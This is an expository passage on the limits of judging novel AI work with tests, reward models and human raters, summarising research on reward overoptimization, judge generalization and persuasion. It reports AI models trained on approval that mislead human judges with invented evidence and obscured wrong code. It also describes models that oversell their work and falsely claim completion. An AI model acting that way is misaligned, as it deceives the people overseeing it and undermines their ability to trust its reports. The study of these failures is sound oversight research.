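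A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. As with checking a proof, the program's novelty doesn't affect the check, but the results cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. A faulty program is more likely to pass if training has rewarded the model for passing similar tests, because the remaining errors will tend to be on inputs the tests don't cover.

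### How far a reward model can be trusted

A reward model has no rule for judging answers, and training a language model against it can produce answers unlike any that people have compared.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when a language model is optimized against a proxy reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or RL, and tracked the gold reward.

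The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for RL,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and its training data. Setting the slope to zero shows where optimization should stop. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain has vanished by d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best point is at 6.25 nats, and at 25 nats the model is no better than when it started. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The RL formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

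Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They think the decline comes mainly from answers drifting out of the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were always better among the rated examples, the reward model may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

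Several details bear on how to control this. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Collecting fresh ratings as the answers change should help more. If developers retrain the reward model k times along the way, the formula predicts an extra gain of

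β · d · ln k,

assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. This resembles DAgger, with the judge instead of the actor getting labels for the situations that training creates.

These models are now old and weak. Gao and colleagues expected that models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately might break the pattern. Later research has still found the pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard of quality. The RL formula also fit the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

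Neither paper gives a rule for how many comparisons a given amount of optimization needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy sees M comparisons between answers and may move at most K nats from its starting point. If p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain in true value is at most

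σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit holds because the gain cannot exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and the smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K). The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons give the policy no information about the rest, so on average each of those is worth no more than a random answer. The best the policy can do is choose the best of roughly 2pM suitable answers, and the largest of N draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

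In this theoretical model, the value of an answer that appears in no comparison is unknown, and more optimization cannot reveal it. That exaggerates the problem, since a real reward model learns something about new answers from similar old ones. But the theoretical model fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the curve flattens as M grows.

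Because this curve is so flat, it takes many ratings to support novel answers. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%. The recommended KL budget grows roughly as ln(pM), where p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 in 1,000, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6 nats, a little less than a model needs to make a one-in-1,000 answer routine.

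### Reward models that pass the easy transfer tests

Distance from the training data only partly explains when a reward model fails, because the model can do well on very different material and then fail on something that looks ordinary. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts to test this. In each, they trained a reward model on one kind of instruction and checked whether it could pick the better of two answers to another kind.

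Many of the results look encouraging. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers about Python programming picked the better answer on 84% of questions about US history. Training on easy visual puzzles led to 75% accuracy on much harder ones. These shifts roughly imitate the one developers hope a judge can make, from work people can assess to work they can't.

Clymer and colleagues also wrote examples to find out what the reward models had learned. When the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, the models often preferred the disobedient answer. They favoured accurate answers even when the instruction asked for a wrong one, and they reproduced common human misconceptions. Their choices matched a crude rule, "pick the answer with less surprising wording", on 70% of the test examples and were correct on 66%. Larger models transferred better between subjects, but on average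 they did no better on the examples designed to expose their failures. On a benchmark of 15 difficult shifts, even the best training method did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on six.

The models are several years old, and ChatGPT wrote much of the data, but the result is still a reason not to conclude from good transfer that a judge has learned the intended standard. A preference for unsurprising wording is an especially poor guide to new work. A judge with that preference would mark down a good proof in unfamiliar notation, but would hardly mark down the clerk's algorithm, because its harmful step can be described in a few ordinary sentences.

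### People as judges

People have the broadest experience of any evaluator and know what they care about, but they have limited time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people's judgement changes when developers train a model to win approval.

The researchers used RL to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and writing programs. The reward was a stand-in for human approval. They used two reward models for the questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after RL, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and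 ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RL | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

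Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

After RL, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on running tests. Each judge wrote three to five tests, and a wrong program could pass them all, whereas before RL it usually failed the first test. In one example, the program written before RL passed 58% of the thorough tests but didn't fool its judge, while the program written after RL passed 27% and did.

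The judges might have done better with more time, and stronger models may behave differently. Every question also had a known answer, so the test involved no new ideas and can't show how much damage novelty does. It does show that training models on human approval can weaken human checking even on familiar tasks, where the judges had the advantages they would lose with a new idea. The reward was at fault, because wrong answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself.

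A judge who discusses a plan with the model that wrote it may also be swayed by the model's skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, measuring how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale. AI moved agreement 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

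The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

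The participants were volunteers in a paid survey and were not asked to audit anything. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an auditor may approve a plan the same afternoon, before the effect fades. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more. If that carries over to judging work, judges would be easier to persuade about a new kind of plan, because none of them would know much about it. One response is to require the model to submit a short written case and give the judges time to check each claim.

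*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more informal account. In it, a researcher who uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily reports that the models often oversell their work, leave parts out and claim to have finished. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or unlike ordinary software engineering, and on tasks where a program can't easily check the result.

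Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helps, but it sometimes accepts a misleading write-up. Reviewers also miss much more cheating if they aren't told what kind to look for. This is a particular problem for novel work, because a new method may allow a new way to cheat. Some checks are still easy. When asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted that it had not.

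The researcher blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during RL and sees no sign of a coherent hostile goal. This is one person's experience with models pushed to their limits, so difficulty, weak checking and unfamiliarity vary together. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like these, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

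### Whether checking is easier than producing

People overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves will have to judge work they couldn't have done. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks they often can. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and says it holds for alignment research too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

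He concedes that people would struggle to find every bug in a large body of code written by a model. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he proposes having another model point out possible bugs. Confirming that a reported bug is real takes much less effort than finding it.

Many people's intuition that checking work is easier than producing it comes from computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP, but most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Critics reply that NP is a biased sample because it includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general.

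The critics give examples of work that is harder to check than to produce. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Someone can plant a flaw in a long program in an hour and leave the buyer to search for months. A buyer can check that a refrigerator is cold, but not all the ways it may fall short over the years.

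Defenders have good answers to some of this. A supervisor doesn't need a method that works on every program, because they can reject one whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. Noticing the refrigerator's faults is still easier than designing a better one.

The most important objection for novel work is that people checking it don't choose what they have to judge. A person writing a program can stick to techniques they understand, but a person checking one must deal with whatever arrives. Rejecting everything unclear would restore some control, but it would also reject good ideas that nobody yet understands, which are much of the reason to want a very capable model. It also requires judges to know when they don't understand, and in experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the models made people more confident about wrong answers.

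Even if checking work is easier than producing it, checking may provide little safety. Plans could be ten times harder to write than to assess, and assessors could still approve half of the bad ones. The useful quantities for oversight are the share of bad work that gets approved and the resources needed to lower that share, and both vary greatly between kinds of work.

### A proof, a drug and an economic plan

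Proofs best support the hope that familiar tests can judge novel work. A proof may take decades to find, but its novelty doesn't make it harder to check, except for any new definitions in its statement.

A model can propose a drug candidate in minutes, but clinical trials take years. Trials can still judge a novel drug, because a randomized trial compares patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not, and recoveries are counted the same way whether the drug's mechanism is familiar or new. Suppose that one candidate in 100 works, that a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time, and that it passes a useless one 2.5% of the time. Without knowing the drugs' mechanisms, we can calculate that only 24% of those that pass one trial work, compared with 91% of those that pass two independent trials.

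But a trial tests only what it was designed to test. If 3,000 patients take the drug, a side effect that affects one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing. Doctors know which organs to monitor for familiar types of drug, but a drug that works in a new way may harm an organ they aren't monitoring, or cause harm after the trial has ended.

A ten-year economic plan has no comparable test. Nobody can run it on half of a country's population and keep the rest as a control group. The familiar test, whether people became better off, gives a result only a decade after the decision, and even then the result may be unclear. Suppose annual growth varies by chance, independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The ten-year average then has a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. A plan that was supposed to add 0.5 points a year but had no effect would still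 appear to have succeeded about one time in seven.

The decision to adopt the plan therefore depends on how people or reward models judge a forecast, and both extrapolate. The model that wrote the plan may also write the most persuasive case for it. Governments can limit the damage by adopting the plan in stages and reversing whatever goes badly, but a plan whose harms first appear in the ninth year would pass eight annual reviews.

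The clerk's algorithm is much easier to judge, because after one day of deliveries, anyone who asked the clinic would learn that it gets its medicines last.
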